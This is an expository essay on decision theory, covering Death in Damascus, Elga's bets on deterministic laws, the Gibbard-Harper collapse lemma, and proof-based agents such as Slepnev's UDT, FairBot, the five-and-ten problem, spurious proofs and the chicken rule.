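Paul may start out confident that he isn't a psychopath and lose that confidence as he reaches for the button. Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus is an extreme case of this kind of change. A traveller in the desert between Damascus and Aleppo learns that Death is coming for her. Death will wait in the city listed in his appointment book, which was written weeks in advance. She is practically certain that the book lists whichever city she will go to, although nothing she does now can change the entry. If she avoided the city in the book, she would live.

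Fusco gives survival a value of 10 and death a value of 0, and starts the traveller with a probability of 0.6 that the book says Damascus. The counterfactual values are then:

U(Damascus) = 0.4 × 10 = 4

U(Aleppo) = 0.6 × 10 = 6

So she sets off for Aleppo. But as she walks she becomes more confident that she will end up there, and therefore more confident that the book says Aleppo. At each moment the value of going to a city is roughly:

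U(city) = 10 × (1 − her probability of going there)

Once she is 90% sure of going to Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 1 and Damascus 9, so she has reason to turn round. The same happens if she heads for Damascus. Whichever city she reaches, she will be certain that she would have done better in the other.

Given that she goes to Damascus, the book almost certainly lists Damascus, and likewise for Aleppo, so the evidential value V stays close to zero for both cities throughout. According to EDT, the choice makes no difference, so she has no reason to reconsider it on the way.

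In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends two-boxing however the agent's confidence shifts. For cases like Damascus, where CDT's advice changes, Brian Skyrms proposed that the agent should raise the probability of any act that looks better than her present mixture of inclinations, recalculate the values, and repeat until nothing changes. In Damascus, this process settles when she gives each city a probability of one half and both are worth 5. She can act on such a mixture only if she can leave the choice to something like a coin. *Cheating Death in Damascus* treats such problems as fatal to both EDT and CDT, and proposes a third theory, functional decision theory.

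### Betting on the laws of nature

Counterfactuals face another difficulty if the laws of nature are deterministic. Ahmed raised it, and Adam Elga turned it into a proof in 2022. The agent has two options, to raise her hand or to keep it down. Let D be a deterministic theory of physics that she is very confident is true. Let H be the most general description of the early state of the universe that, together with D, implies that she raises her hand. She considers two bets:

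- In the first bet, raising her hand wins $k if D is true, and keeping it down wins $k if D is false.
- In the second bet, she gets $m if H is true, whatever she does. She gets a further, smaller sum, $t, if she keeps her hand down.

Elga thinks that she should raise her hand in the first bet, because she is confident of D. The second is a version of Newcomb's problem with H in place of the prediction, so a causal theorist should keep her hand down. The proof shows that no way of supposing an act gives both answers. It uses the probabilities that she assigns on each supposition:

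| | H and D | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppose she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Suppose she keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros follow from the definition of H. If D and H are both true, she raises her hand, and if D is true without H, she doesn't. Elga assumes the other entries are positive. Raising her hand is better in the first bet only if a is greater than d + f. Keeping it down is better in the second bet, however small t is, only if a + b is no greater than d. These conditions can't both hold, because the first requires a to be greater than d and the second requires it to be less.

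The conflict arises because she has to decide what to hold fixed. On Lewis's approach, she holds the past fixed and allows a small miracle. H then has the same probability on either supposition, so a + b = d, and she keeps her hand down in the first bet, betting against a theory she firmly believes. If she holds the laws fixed instead, she bets sensibly on D but has to treat the early universe as depending on her hand, so she raises it for $m in the second bet. EDT avoids this problem because D and H are both likely given that she raises her hand, so she raises it in the first bet and, if t is small enough, in the second.

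In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco replies that the proof works only if the agent uses the same probabilities in both bets. She may start with the same ones, but the prizes on offer affect what she expects to do, and this changes her probabilities for what the laws predict. Fusco illustrates the point with two problems set in New Jersey:

- A predictor has left you $10 in Hoboken if she foresaw that you would stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if she foresaw that you would go there. You start out 75% confident of staying, so staying is worth $7.50 and going $3.75. Staying looks better still as you grow surer of it.
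- A predictor has put $20 in your bank account if she foresaw that you would stay in Hoboken. Another $5 is waiting in Secaucus whatever she foresaw. Going is better by $5 at any probabilities.

On Skyrms's method, you stay in the first problem and go in the second. When you act, you are nearly sure of Hoboken in one case and of Secaucus in the other, so a proof like Elga's has no single set of final probabilities to work on. If someone offers both of Elga's bets at once, the payoffs add up to a new problem. Keeping the hand down is then better in every case only if t is larger than k, so when t is not larger than k, CDT's commitment to two-boxing doesn't settle the choice.

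This reply seems incomplete. If the agent's suppositions hold the past fixed, a + b = d whatever her current probabilities are. So even when she is almost certain that she will raise her hand, she will calculate that keeping it down would be at least as good in the first bet, since D would then have been false. The answer to the first bet depends on how supposing an act changes the probabilities, and Fusco deliberately says very little about that.

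Other causal theorists have tried to repair the counterfactual. Gallow offers a semantics on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different if you had chosen otherwise, and *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* also argues that a causalist can bet sensibly on the laws. Joyce says that if D is true, one of the agent's options is impossible and she isn't facing a real decision, so she can ignore that case. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, concludes that Newcomb cases support CDT and Ahmed's cases support EDT, and that getting both kinds right requires a new theory.

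### The collapse lemma

Egan's cases suggest a compromise between CDT and EDT. In Murder Lesion, Mary is deciding whether to shoot a dictator, and wants to do it only if she will hit him. She may have a brain lesion that makes people murderous and also gives them bad aim. She is fairly confident that she would hit him if she shot, because she doesn't expect to shoot and has no particular reason to suspect the lesion. If she found herself shooting, she would suspect it. Egan thinks she should still use counterfactuals, but with the probabilities she would give them once she knew what she had done. Jeffrey similarly said that an agent should choose for the person she expects to be when she has chosen.

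There now appear to be three quantities that could serve as the weight on an outcome:

1. P(s|a), which EDT uses.
2. P(cf(s|a)), which Gibbard and Harper use.
3. P(cf(s|a) | a), the probability of the counterfactual given that she does the act, which Egan uses.

Fusco (2025), in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, argues that these can't be three distinct things. The lemma, which goes back to Gibbard and Harper's own paper, shows that the first and third are equal. It assumes that whenever a is true, cf(s|a) is true if and only if s is. This holds on the nearest-worlds account so long as no other world is as close to the actual world as the actual world is to itself. The proof also needs a to have a probability above zero:

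P(cf(s|a) | a) = P(cf(s|a) and a) / P(a) = P(s and a) / P(a) = P(s|a)

Egan's proposal is therefore EDT stated in different terms. That is awkward for him, because he thinks two-boxing is right in Newcomb's problem and EDT recommends one-boxing. Fusco shows that the equivalence still holds if we follow Lewis and replace "s would result" with a statement about what the chances would be.

A causal theorist can respond that Egan's argument is just the evidential argument she had already rejected. Fusco prefers to question whether an agent should update on her own act by conditioning. Suppose Mary gives s probability zero, but is certain that doing a would give s a chance of 10%. After doing a, she should presumably give s a probability of 10%. Conditioning can't produce this change, since it never raises a probability from zero. If accepting a claim about chances requires some other rule, the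 third quantity isn't always the probability an agent should have after acting. Fusco presents this as the start of a reply and doesn't fully defend it.

The lemma doesn't make the second quantity equal to the other two, so CDT and EDT remain different theories. Someone who expects to take both of Newcomb's boxes assigns a probability of about 0.01 to "if I took one box, I would get the million", but her probability for the same counterfactual conditional on taking one box is 0.99. So the two sides can agree on what the counterfactual means and still disagree about whether to assess it before or after adding the act to her beliefs. In Death in Damascus, the traveller moves from the first assessment to the second as she walks to Aleppo. Her probability that she would survive there starts at 0.6 and falls towards zero, which is roughly what her probability conditional on going there was from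 the start.

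## The case for choosing by provable implication

A proof-based agent can't use conditional probabilities, and the counterfactuals of causal decision theory require someone to supply a ranking of worlds or a causal model. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), the programmer Vladimir Slepnev proposed doing without both. If an agent has its own source code and the source code of its world, the consequences of an action can be whatever the agent can prove from the statement that it takes that action. Slepnev hoped that results like this would one day make separate theories of counterfactuals unnecessary.

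In *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), Vladimir Nesov credits the idea to several people. Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested that a decision can control the world from places other than the agent's own location, for example through someone's prediction of it. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory had the agent work out these effects by mathematical reasoning, but left the reasoning to an unspecified "mathematical intuition module". Slepnev replaced the module with a search for proofs.

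### The algorithm

In Slepnev's set-up the world is a program with no inputs. Somewhere inside, it runs the agent, and at the end it returns a utility. The agent is also a program with no inputs, and it returns a number that stands for an action. Neither program involves any chance, and the agent has the full text of both. Write A for the agent's output and U for the world's. The agent does the following:

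1. Go through every proof in PA up to some fixed maximum length.
2. Whenever a proof ends in a statement of the form "A = a → U = u", store the pair (a, u).
3. After the last proof, find the stored pair with the highest u and return its a.

If the search finds nothing, the agent returns a default action. It never runs the world program, because that program runs the agent, and the two would call each other forever. The proof search always ends because the list of proofs is finite, though it would take far too long to be practical. Slepnev wanted to show that a program with perfect knowledge of its own code can still compare actions that it isn't going to take.

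### Newcomb's problem with a copied program

The predictor in Newcomb's problem can now be something definite, a run of the agent's own program. Let action 1 be taking the closed box and action 2 be taking both. The world program has two steps:

- Run the agent. If it returns 1, put $1,000,000 in the closed box. If it returns 2, leave the box empty.
- Run the agent again. If it returns 1, pay out the contents of the closed box. If it returns 2, pay out the contents plus $1,000.

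PA proves two implications:

A = 1 → U = 1,000,000

A = 2 → U = 1,000

To prove the first implication, suppose A = 1. Both steps run the same program, so both runs return 1. The first step fills the box, and the second pays out its contents. To prove the second implication, suppose A = 2. The first step then leaves the box empty, and the second pays out only $1,000. These proofs are short and use only the text of the world program, so the agent finds them without analysing its own deliberation. Action 1 has the higher utility, so the agent takes one box.

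This isn't quite a proof that it does, because the agent might also store other pairs. If it returns 1, then "A = 2 → U = 5,000,000" is a true statement, and a proof of it would have sent the agent to the wrong action. The following argument excludes this:

1. Let (a, u) be the best pair that the agent stores. Its u is at least 1,000,000, since the agent has stored (1, 1,000,000).
2. The agent returns a, so "A = a" is true.
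3. PA proves only truths, so "A = a → U = u" is true, and therefore U = u.
4. The world pays either 1,000,000 or 1,000. So U is 1,000,000, and A is 1.

The agent makes the "if" part of its best theorem true by acting on it. If that theorem overstated the action's utility, it would therefore be false, which can't happen if PA is sound.

PA can't carry out this argument itself, because the third step relies on the truth of everything PA proves. Writing out the agent's entire computation line by line would also prove that A = 1, but that proof is much longer than the agent's limit. So the agent chooses without first having a proof of what it will choose.

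### Holding the box fixed

A causal decision theorist would hold the contents of the closed box fixed and, as before, take both boxes. An agent that reasons like this finds the closed box empty and gets $1,000.

Getting the causal answer from the world program requires changing the result of the second run while leaving the first unchanged, but both are runs of the same deterministic program. Two of the four payoffs in the usual table for Newcomb's problem, $0 and $1,001,000, would require that program to return different outputs on the same (empty) input. PA refutes both cases, so the proof-based agent leaves them out of its comparison.

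Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, make the same point about a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A causal agent treats the probability p that the other player cooperates as fixed, so it calculates an expected payoff of 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, and it defects. But because the programs are identical, cooperating implies a payoff of 2 and defecting implies 1. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent considering a different action should suppose that its algorithm's output changes wherever the algorithm runs, an idea that functional decision theory shares.

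Many decision theorists still think it is rational to defect against one's copy. They give the same reason as in the original Newcomb's problem, that the other run is over by the time of the choice and nothing can alter it. This argument is harder to make for a program, because both runs go through identical steps with identical information, so the agent can't tell whether its present calculation determines what goes in the box or what gets taken from it. Still, the proofs establish only what follows from the agent's output, so they don't refute the causal theorist, who can still deny that a chooser should care about that.

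### Dependence from the code alone

A proof-based agent can deduce for itself that the prediction depends on its choice, whereas a causal model has to include that dependence from the start. Soares and Fallenstein think it is unclear how to build such a model when the agent is part of the world being modeled. The model needs a single node for "the agent's action", but an accurate description of the world would represent the agent only as transistors, possibly spread over several machines.

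Nesov gives a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor uses a program that is written differently from the agent but computes the same output. Someone who searches the world's code for the agent will find it only in the second step, where it picks up the boxes, and may conclude that the first step doesn't depend on it. But if PA can prove that the two programs return the same output, "A = 1 → U = 1,000,000" is still provable, and the agent takes one box. Nesov thinks even writing the world as a function of the action is harmful, because it tempts us to treat everything else as fixed. He would instead insert the agent's code into the world's, keep no record of where, and leave the agent to find everything that depends on its action.

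One commenter on Slepnev's post asked what the proof search adds to the much simpler method of replacing each call to the agent with the constant 1, running the world, doing the same with 2, and picking the number with the better result. Slepnev conceded that it adds little when the calls are visible. The proof search is better when they are disguised, as in Nesov's example, if the proof of equivalence is short enough to find. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, gives the same reason for studying these agents: they can recognise copies of themselves by deduction.

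Relying on the code has the odd consequence that it can matter how the world program is written, even if the value it returns stays the same. If the agent takes one box, the world program returns 1,000,000, and so does a program that consists of the single instruction "return 1,000,000", but only the first program's output depends on the agent. Slepnev noticed this while working on a later version of the algorithm, in *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012). His proof that the later agent chooses correctly may fail if the world program is replaced by another that returns the same value. He was content with this, since nobody wants all such programs to count as the same decision problem.

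The method is also of little use in some worlds. Slepnev assumes that the payoff depends only on the agent's output. If the world program can read the agent's code, it can single out any algorithm and penalise it, so no agent does well everywhere. Games between two players with different payoffs are also difficult. To prove how the other player's choice relates to its own, an agent would have to prove that the other's search won't find a still better option, which would require assuming that PA is consistent.

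The method also works only for suppositions about the agent itself. If the agent can easily prove that another program returns 1, it can also prove that the program returning 2 implies any utility value. Slepnev says that an agent reasoning about others in this way "will fail miserably".

### FairBot and PrudentBot

The best-known results about proof-based choice concern agents that reason about each other. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) observe that a player in that game wants to know what her opponent would do if she cooperated or if she defected. They claim that the structure of provability supplies "a genuine framework for counterfactual reasoning" of this kind. Their main example, FairBot, cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. It follows from Löb's theorem that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself.

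Earlier writers had achieved cooperation between copies with a program that cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. Two such programs defect against each other if they differ by a single character. FairBot is more tolerant. Take two FairBots written in different programming languages, and let C₁ and C₂ be the statements that the first and the second cooperate. Then:

1. From the two programs, PA proves □C₁→C₂ and □C₂→C₁.
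2. A proof of "C₁ and C₂" would contain a proof of each half. So PA proves □(C₁ and C₂) → (C₁ and C₂).
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "C₁ and C₂".

The programs do not have to look alike. If PA is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates, because FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent cooperates too.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, even though FairBot would gain more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself. PrudentBot has to search for this second proof in a stronger theory, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot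 because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that PA is consistent.

These results about cooperation are strong, but they give only limited support to the claim about counterfactuals. FairBot looks for a proof about its opponent's action and never compares the utilities of its own two actions. PrudentBot also looks for a proof about a match that isn't taking place, between its opponent and DefectBot, but that match has a definite outcome, which anyone could find by giving the opponent a different input. Slepnev's agent, by contrast, has to evaluate what would happen if a program with no inputs returned something it doesn't return. Barasz and colleagues are also cautious about applying their results to rational agents in general, because their players can read each other's code perfectly and may need impossibly long computations.

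### An action as an extra axiom

Slepnev's agent reaches the same answer as evidential decision theory (EDT) in Newcomb's problem, and Abram Demski argues in *Troll Bridge* that this is no coincidence. He regards proof-based decision theory as essentially a version of EDT, because both evaluate an action by adding it to what the agent already knows, just as the agent would add an observation, and seeing what the world then looks like.

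A basic fact of logic, the deduction theorem, makes the comparison exact. PA proves "A = a → U = u" if and only if PA with "A = a" as an extra axiom proves "U = u". This is Ramsey's recipe for conditionals with a set of axioms in place of a stock of beliefs. The link to the evidential formula is just as close. Take an agent whose probabilities respect PA, so that anything PA refutes has probability zero. If PA proves "A = a → U = u", then "A = a and U is not u" has probability zero. So long as P(A = a) is above zero, it follows that:

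P(U = u | A = a) = 1

The evidential value of the action is therefore u, the same number that the proof-based agent stores. Dai's original theory already had this form, since Benson-Tilsen describes it as conditioning on the statement that the algorithm follows a certain policy.

The two kinds of agent still act on different evidence. An evidentialist acts on any correlation she believes in, including the statistics about smokers and lesions. A proof-based agent acts only on connections it can derive from the code, which don't include population frequencies, so it is immune to the ordinary Smoking Lesion problem. Demski's case rests on the Troll Bridge problem, in which the agent's action would reveal a fault in its own logic.

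Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the danger of treating actions as observations with an agent that is almost certain it will take the worse of two actions, and that will take the better one only if cosmic rays disturb its hardware. Given that it takes the better action, it has probably been damaged and should pay a large sum to be reset. The better action then looks worse because its evaluation includes a possible cause of the action. An evidentialist may answer that an agent this sure of its choice has little left to deliberate about, but a program that can read its own code is always at risk of becoming that sure.

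### Where implication replaces the counterfactual

In the second step of the algorithm, Slepnev's agent looks for a proof of "A = a → U = u" instead of using cf(U = u | A = a), as a causal theorist would. Benson-Tilsen describes the implication as a stand-in for the claim that utility u would result if the algorithm were to output a, and warns that the two need not correspond.

For the action the agent takes, the "if" part is true, so on the nearest-worlds account the implication and the counterfactual are both true exactly when U = u. For every other action, the implication is vacuously true, so its truth tells the agent nothing. The agent relies on the much stronger condition that PA proves the implication within the limit.

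Another comment on Slepnev's post shows what can go wrong when an agent relies on implications that are judged probable instead of proved. Suppose action 1 yields a utility of 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, and an adviser tells the agent how probable each implication is. The adviser is 99% confident of "A = 1 → U = 1" and of "A = 2 → U = 5", so the agent takes action 2 and receives 5. Both of the adviser's statements are now true, the first because the agent didn't take action 1, so no test of their accuracy would expose the bad advice. In PA, a proof of "A = 1 → U = 1", together with the obvious proof of "A = 1 → U = 1,000", would give a proof that the agent doesn't take action 1.

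Slepnev's next model, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), removes the arbitrary limit on proof length by giving the agent an oracle, an idealised device that correctly answers whether PA proves a given statement. It also adds the chicken rule, which keeps PA from proving that the agent won't take some action. In Newcomb's problem PA then proves exactly one utility for each action, 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for both, even though one "if" part is false. The agent can treat these numbers as what each action would yield only because PA can't prove which "if" part is false.

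## How true but empty implications mislead a proof-based agent

Empty implications about an action do no harm so long as PA can't prove that the agent doesn't take that action. Once PA can prove it, all of these implications are provable too, and the agent may reject a good action because it has found a valid proof that the action pays badly. Such a proof is called a spurious proof. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev credits the logician Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the danger. (UDT is short for updateless decision theory.)

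### Five dollars or ten

The standard example is the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about how much money it gets. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, discusses it for agents that take an action only after proving that the action achieves some goal. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use a simpler agent. Their world program returns 5 if A = 5 and 10 if A = 10. The agent, which has the code of both programs, does the following:

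1. Spend a long but limited time searching for proofs of statements of the form "(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If one of the proved statements has x greater than y, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

One would expect the search to turn up nothing in favour of the $5, so that the agent takes the $10. In fact, it takes the $5 if its search is long enough. Let S be the statement:

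(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)

The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that S has a proof, and that the proof is short enough for the agent to find.
2. S gives the $5 a higher utility than the $10, so the agent takes the $5. Therefore A = 5.
3. The world program then returns 5, so "A = 5 → U = 5" is true.
4. Since A = 5, the statement "A = 10" is false. So "A = 10 → U = 0" is true, because its "if" part is false.
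5. Both halves of S are true. So if S is provable, S is true.
6. Everything so far follows from the code of the two programs, so PA can prove it. That is, PA proves □S→S.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
8. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

S is true, its proof is valid, and the agent follows its instructions. But the second half of S is true only because the agent leaves the $10 behind, which it does because it has proved S. PA also proves "A = 10 → U = 10" from the world program. This doesn't contradict the second half of S, because together they imply that A isn't 10. The agent therefore has no error to discover, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that more thinking or learning won't help it.

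People don't seem to have this trouble. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may have odd beliefs about the case where she takes the $5, such as that she must have gone blind. She still chooses correctly because those beliefs are about the worse option, whereas the agent's odd belief is about the better one.

### Length and order of the search

The seventh and eighth steps skip over a difficulty. Löb's theorem says that S has a proof, but it doesn't say that the proof is short enough for a program with a limited search to find. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version that fills this gap. He measures the length of a proof in characters, since a proof of three lines is no use if one line is too long for any computer to store. Write □ₖp for "p has a proof of at most k characters". Roughly, the theorem is:

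If PA proves that □ₘp(k) → p(k) for every k, where m = f(k), then PA proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

Here p(k) is a statement about the number k, and f is any computable function that grows fast enough.

Now let S(k) be the statement S for an agent that searches proofs of up to k characters. The argument about the two bills shows that □ₖS(k) → S(k), so PA proves S(k) for every sufficiently large k. A single general proof covers all these cases. Applying it to a particular agent only requires writing out k, which takes about log k binary digits. For large k, the resulting proof is far shorter than k characters, and the agent finds it. So a longer search makes this agent more likely to fail.

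Critch developed the theorem to show that two copies of FairBot cooperate even when their searches are limited. He had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and all of them got it wrong at first, because it seems that each copy must wait for the other to go first. FairBot cooperates through the same reasoning that costs the five-and-ten agent $5. In both cases, a proof that the agent will act in some way leads it to act that way.

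Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by making the $10 a default, which the agent takes only if it finds no proof in favour of the $5. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* considers a more even-handed agent, which takes whichever action it first proves to be better. If it tries short proofs first, it will probably take the $10, since the correct utilities are easy to derive from such a simple world program.

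This defence is fragile because the correct proof gets longer as the world gets harder to predict, and the spurious proof doesn't have to. Suppose the world program does a long calculation before paying out 10. A correct proof has to follow that calculation to the end, but a spurious proof can ignore it, because an implication about an action the agent doesn't take is true whatever the program would have paid for that action.

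Slepnev's original agent is safer because it finishes its search before comparing utilities. The spurious pair (10, 0) does no harm if the agent has also stored (10, 10), which requires the proof of "A = 10 → U = 10" to fit within the limit. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev objects that this limit is a "magic constant" that nobody can derive from the world program alone. An agent with no limit has to decide when to stop, and it may stop at a spurious proof before reaching the real one.

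### A valid proof from a hostile source

Slepnev's 2012 example shows that an agent can go wrong even if it checks every proof it relies on. The agent receives a proof from outside. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it works out for itself what to do. The world pays 5 if the agent takes action 1 and 10 if it does anything else.

A hostile program, which Slepnev calls Q, supplies the proof. The agent's code refers to "the output of Q" because a proof can't be long enough to contain a complete copy of itself. Let X be the statement:

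(A = 1 → U = 5) and (A ≠ 1 → U ≤ 5)

Q goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, then hands it to the agent. If X is provable, Q will find a proof, and the agent will confirm that it is valid and take action 1. The agent then gets 5, which makes the first half of X true. The second half is true because "A ≠ 1" is false. So if X is provable, it is true, and PA can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, X is provable. The agent therefore takes action 1 and gets 5 when it could have had 10.

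An agent can safely accept a proof about prime numbers from anyone, provided that it checks the proof, because facts about primes don't depend on what anyone believes. A proof about the agent's own action is different because the agent's response to the proof can affect whether the "if" parts of the implications it proves are true. Slepnev concludes that guaranteeing valid proofs isn't enough for a proof searcher, since valid proofs can lead an agent to take any action.

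A searcher can find a spurious proof first even if nobody designed it to mislead the agent. To save time, a programmer might make it start with whichever actions are likely to have short proofs. If the world program does a long calculation whenever the agent takes the better action, this search order could turn up the spurious proof first. The same proof would lead the agent to the correct choice, by luck, if the long calculation ended in a payment of 0 instead of 10.

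### Agents that know their own search order

Benson-Tilsen worked out what happens when an agent knows its own search order. The agent has an oracle for provability in PA, so proof length doesn't matter. For each action a, it goes through the possible utilities in a fixed order and stores the first u for which PA proves "A = a → U = u". It then takes the action with the highest stored utility. The world is simple enough for PA to prove the true utility of every action.

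Benson-Tilsen first shows that, for each action, this agent stores either the true utility or the first utility on the list. If it stored any other utility, PA would prove two different utilities for that action, and so would prove that the agent doesn't take it. Every implication from the action would then be provable, including the one with the first utility on the list, so the agent would have stored that utility and stopped searching.

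This can go wrong in the choice between the two bills. Suppose the list for the $5 bill starts with 5 and the list for the $10 bill starts with 0. The agent must store 5 for the $5 bill, since that is both the true utility and the first one it tries. For the $10 bill, it stores either 10 or 0.

1. Suppose that PA proves A ≠ 10.
2. Then "A = 10 → U = 0" is also provable. The agent tries 0 first, so it stores 0 for the $10 bill.
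3. It has stored 5 for the other bill, so it takes the $5. Therefore A ≠ 10.
4. PA can carry out these steps, so it proves □(A ≠ 10) → A ≠ 10. By Löb's theorem, it proves A ≠ 10.

The agent takes the $5. If it had tried 10 first for the $10 bill, it would have stored 10 and chosen correctly.

The second step, in which PA derives "the agent will use this proof" from "there is a proof", requires information about the search order. Benson-Tilsen notes that this step can't always be legitimate, because otherwise a matching argument would prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

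Benson-Tilsen's main theorem gives a way to calculate the agent's action from the true utilities and the first entry on each list. It follows that the agent is guaranteed the best result in every world of this type if and only if every action's list starts with the highest possible utility, or with a symbol for infinity if there is no highest. To see why other lists fail, let A be the action whose list has the lowest first entry, and suppose that some possible utility is higher than that entry. In a world where another action yields this higher utility, the agent never takes A, however much utility A would yield.

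Starting from infinity works because it ensures that PA never proves that the agent doesn't take a given action. If PA did prove this, the agent would store infinity for that action, then take either that action or another for which it had also stored infinity. Either way, it would take an action that PA had proved it doesn't take. PA proves only truths, so this never happens, and the agent finds the correct utility for each action.

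### Uncertainty about the world

A real machine may know its own source code, but it can't be certain that its hardware will run the code correctly, so it will never be completely sure what it is going to do. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this uncertainty removes the problem, partly because the spurious proof often survives it. An agent that is 95% certain that it faces the five-and-ten problem can go through the same reasoning about that 95%.

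If an agent is uncertain enough to give every action some chance of being taken, the probability of an outcome given each action is well-defined, but it can still mislead the agent. For example, an agent that would take the better action only if cosmic rays had damaged its hardware expects that action to go badly, because conditioning on the action also means conditioning on the damage.

An agent can get better estimates if it is made to try each action occasionally, a strategy known as epsilon-exploration. If it plays similar games often enough, it learns that taking the $10 pays 10. This works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore. Otherwise, it might treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing from it about ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest making the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

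Even then, the agent learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. In their example, a candidate for a job as a security guard is interviewed by someone who can read her source code. She might profit from stealing as a rare random experiment, because the interviewer can't foresee it or doesn't think a one-off lapse matters. But the interviewer wouldn't hire her if stealing were her policy. If she relies on exploration, she will therefore be wrong about what would happen if she were a thief.

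A commenter on Slepnev's halting-oracle post suggested using randomness only inside the proofs. We imagine that each run of the agent has a small chance p of being replaced by a program that acts at random, then see which outcomes become nearly certain, given an action, as p shrinks to zero. Slepnev objected that the copies of the agent would have to randomise together. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the agent normally takes both boxes, and that the prediction and the choice are separate runs, each replaced independently. If the choosing run takes one box, it must have been replaced, but the predicting run was almost certainly normal, so the closed box is almost certainly empty. One-boxing then looks almost worthless, as it does to a causal decision theorist who expects to take both boxes. If the two runs always randomise together, one-boxing looks worth $1,000,000. We therefore have to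 decide in advance which parts of the world vary with the agent's action, which the proofs were supposed to establish.

### The chicken rule

The best-known remedy is the chicken rule, which Vladimir Nesov had put into words by April 2011: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Slepnev made it the first step of the agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*:

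1. If PA proves that A ≠ a for some action a, take a at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a utility u such that PA proves "A = a → U = u".
3. Take the action with the highest u.

The name comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The agent threatens to take any action that PA proves it won't take, which would make PA wrong. The agent needs an oracle for the first step because no finite search can establish that a proof doesn't exist.

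To see that the rule works, suppose that a chicken-playing agent faces the two bills and checks the $10 first.

1. The world program supplies a proof of "A = 10 → U = 10".
2. Suppose that PA also proves the spurious implication "A = 10 → U = 0".
3. U can't be both 10 and 0, so PA proves A ≠ 10.
4. By the chicken rule, the agent takes the $10.
5. PA can follow this too. Since PA proves A ≠ 10, it also proves □(A ≠ 10), and it can see from the agent's code that this leads to A = 10.
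6. PA therefore proves both A ≠ 10 and A = 10, so it is inconsistent.

PA is consistent, so the spurious proof can't exist. For an action the agent checks later, a proof that the agent doesn't take it would mean that PA proves something false, but not necessarily that PA is inconsistent. If everything PA proves is true, that proof can't exist either. Slepnev's post originally said "inconsistent" for this case, and he changed it to "unsound" after a reader objected.

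The rule blocks the second step of the original argument for taking the $5. If S were provable, PA would prove A ≠ 10, and the agent would take the $10. S would then be false, so PA can no longer derive □S→S.

The code fully determines the agent's choice, and someone who accepts that PA is sound can work out from it that the agent takes the $10. PA can't prove this, because it can't prove that the first step never applies. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including A ≠ 10, so a proof that PA never refutes any action would also prove that PA is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof in PA.

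An agent without an oracle can use a limited version of the rule. Its length limit for proofs of A ≠ a must be slightly higher than its limit for proofs of utilities, because joining the two implications in the third step adds some characters. Consistency is then enough for every action, since PA can prove the output of any ordinary program that halts. But the argument fails at its first step if the correct implication has no proof within the limit.

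Benson-Tilsen's theorem is a strong argument for the rule, because starting every list at infinity has the same effect. But the paper also gives three reasons to be uneasy:

- The agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge.
- It is unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code.
- The rule is hard to carry over to probabilities. An agent that takes any action with probability zero may, in one framework, only ensure that each action's probability is infinitesimal instead of zero.

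The second doubt matters because an agent looking for unnecessary code might well delete the chicken rule. The rule's condition is never met in normal operation, so the agent could conclude that the line is safe to remove, but removing it would bring back the spurious proofs.

### Building the rule into the search

An agent may not need a separate chicken rule. In *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2017), Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, restates the method in provability logic, which treats □ as a logical operator and leaves out the details of arithmetic. The agent has finitely many actions and ranks finitely many outcomes. It finds every provable implication from an action to an outcome, then takes the action that provably implies the best outcome. In the comments, he remarks that the chicken rule is gone and that he can't remember why it was needed.

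Fallenstein answers that the earlier agent looked for only one utility per action, so a spurious low value could replace the true one. The new agent looks at every utility for each action. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take some action, PA would also prove that the action leads to the best outcome on the list. The agent would then take that action, or another action it had proved leads to the same outcome. This is the chicken rule in another form, much like Benson-Tilsen's lists that start with the highest utility.

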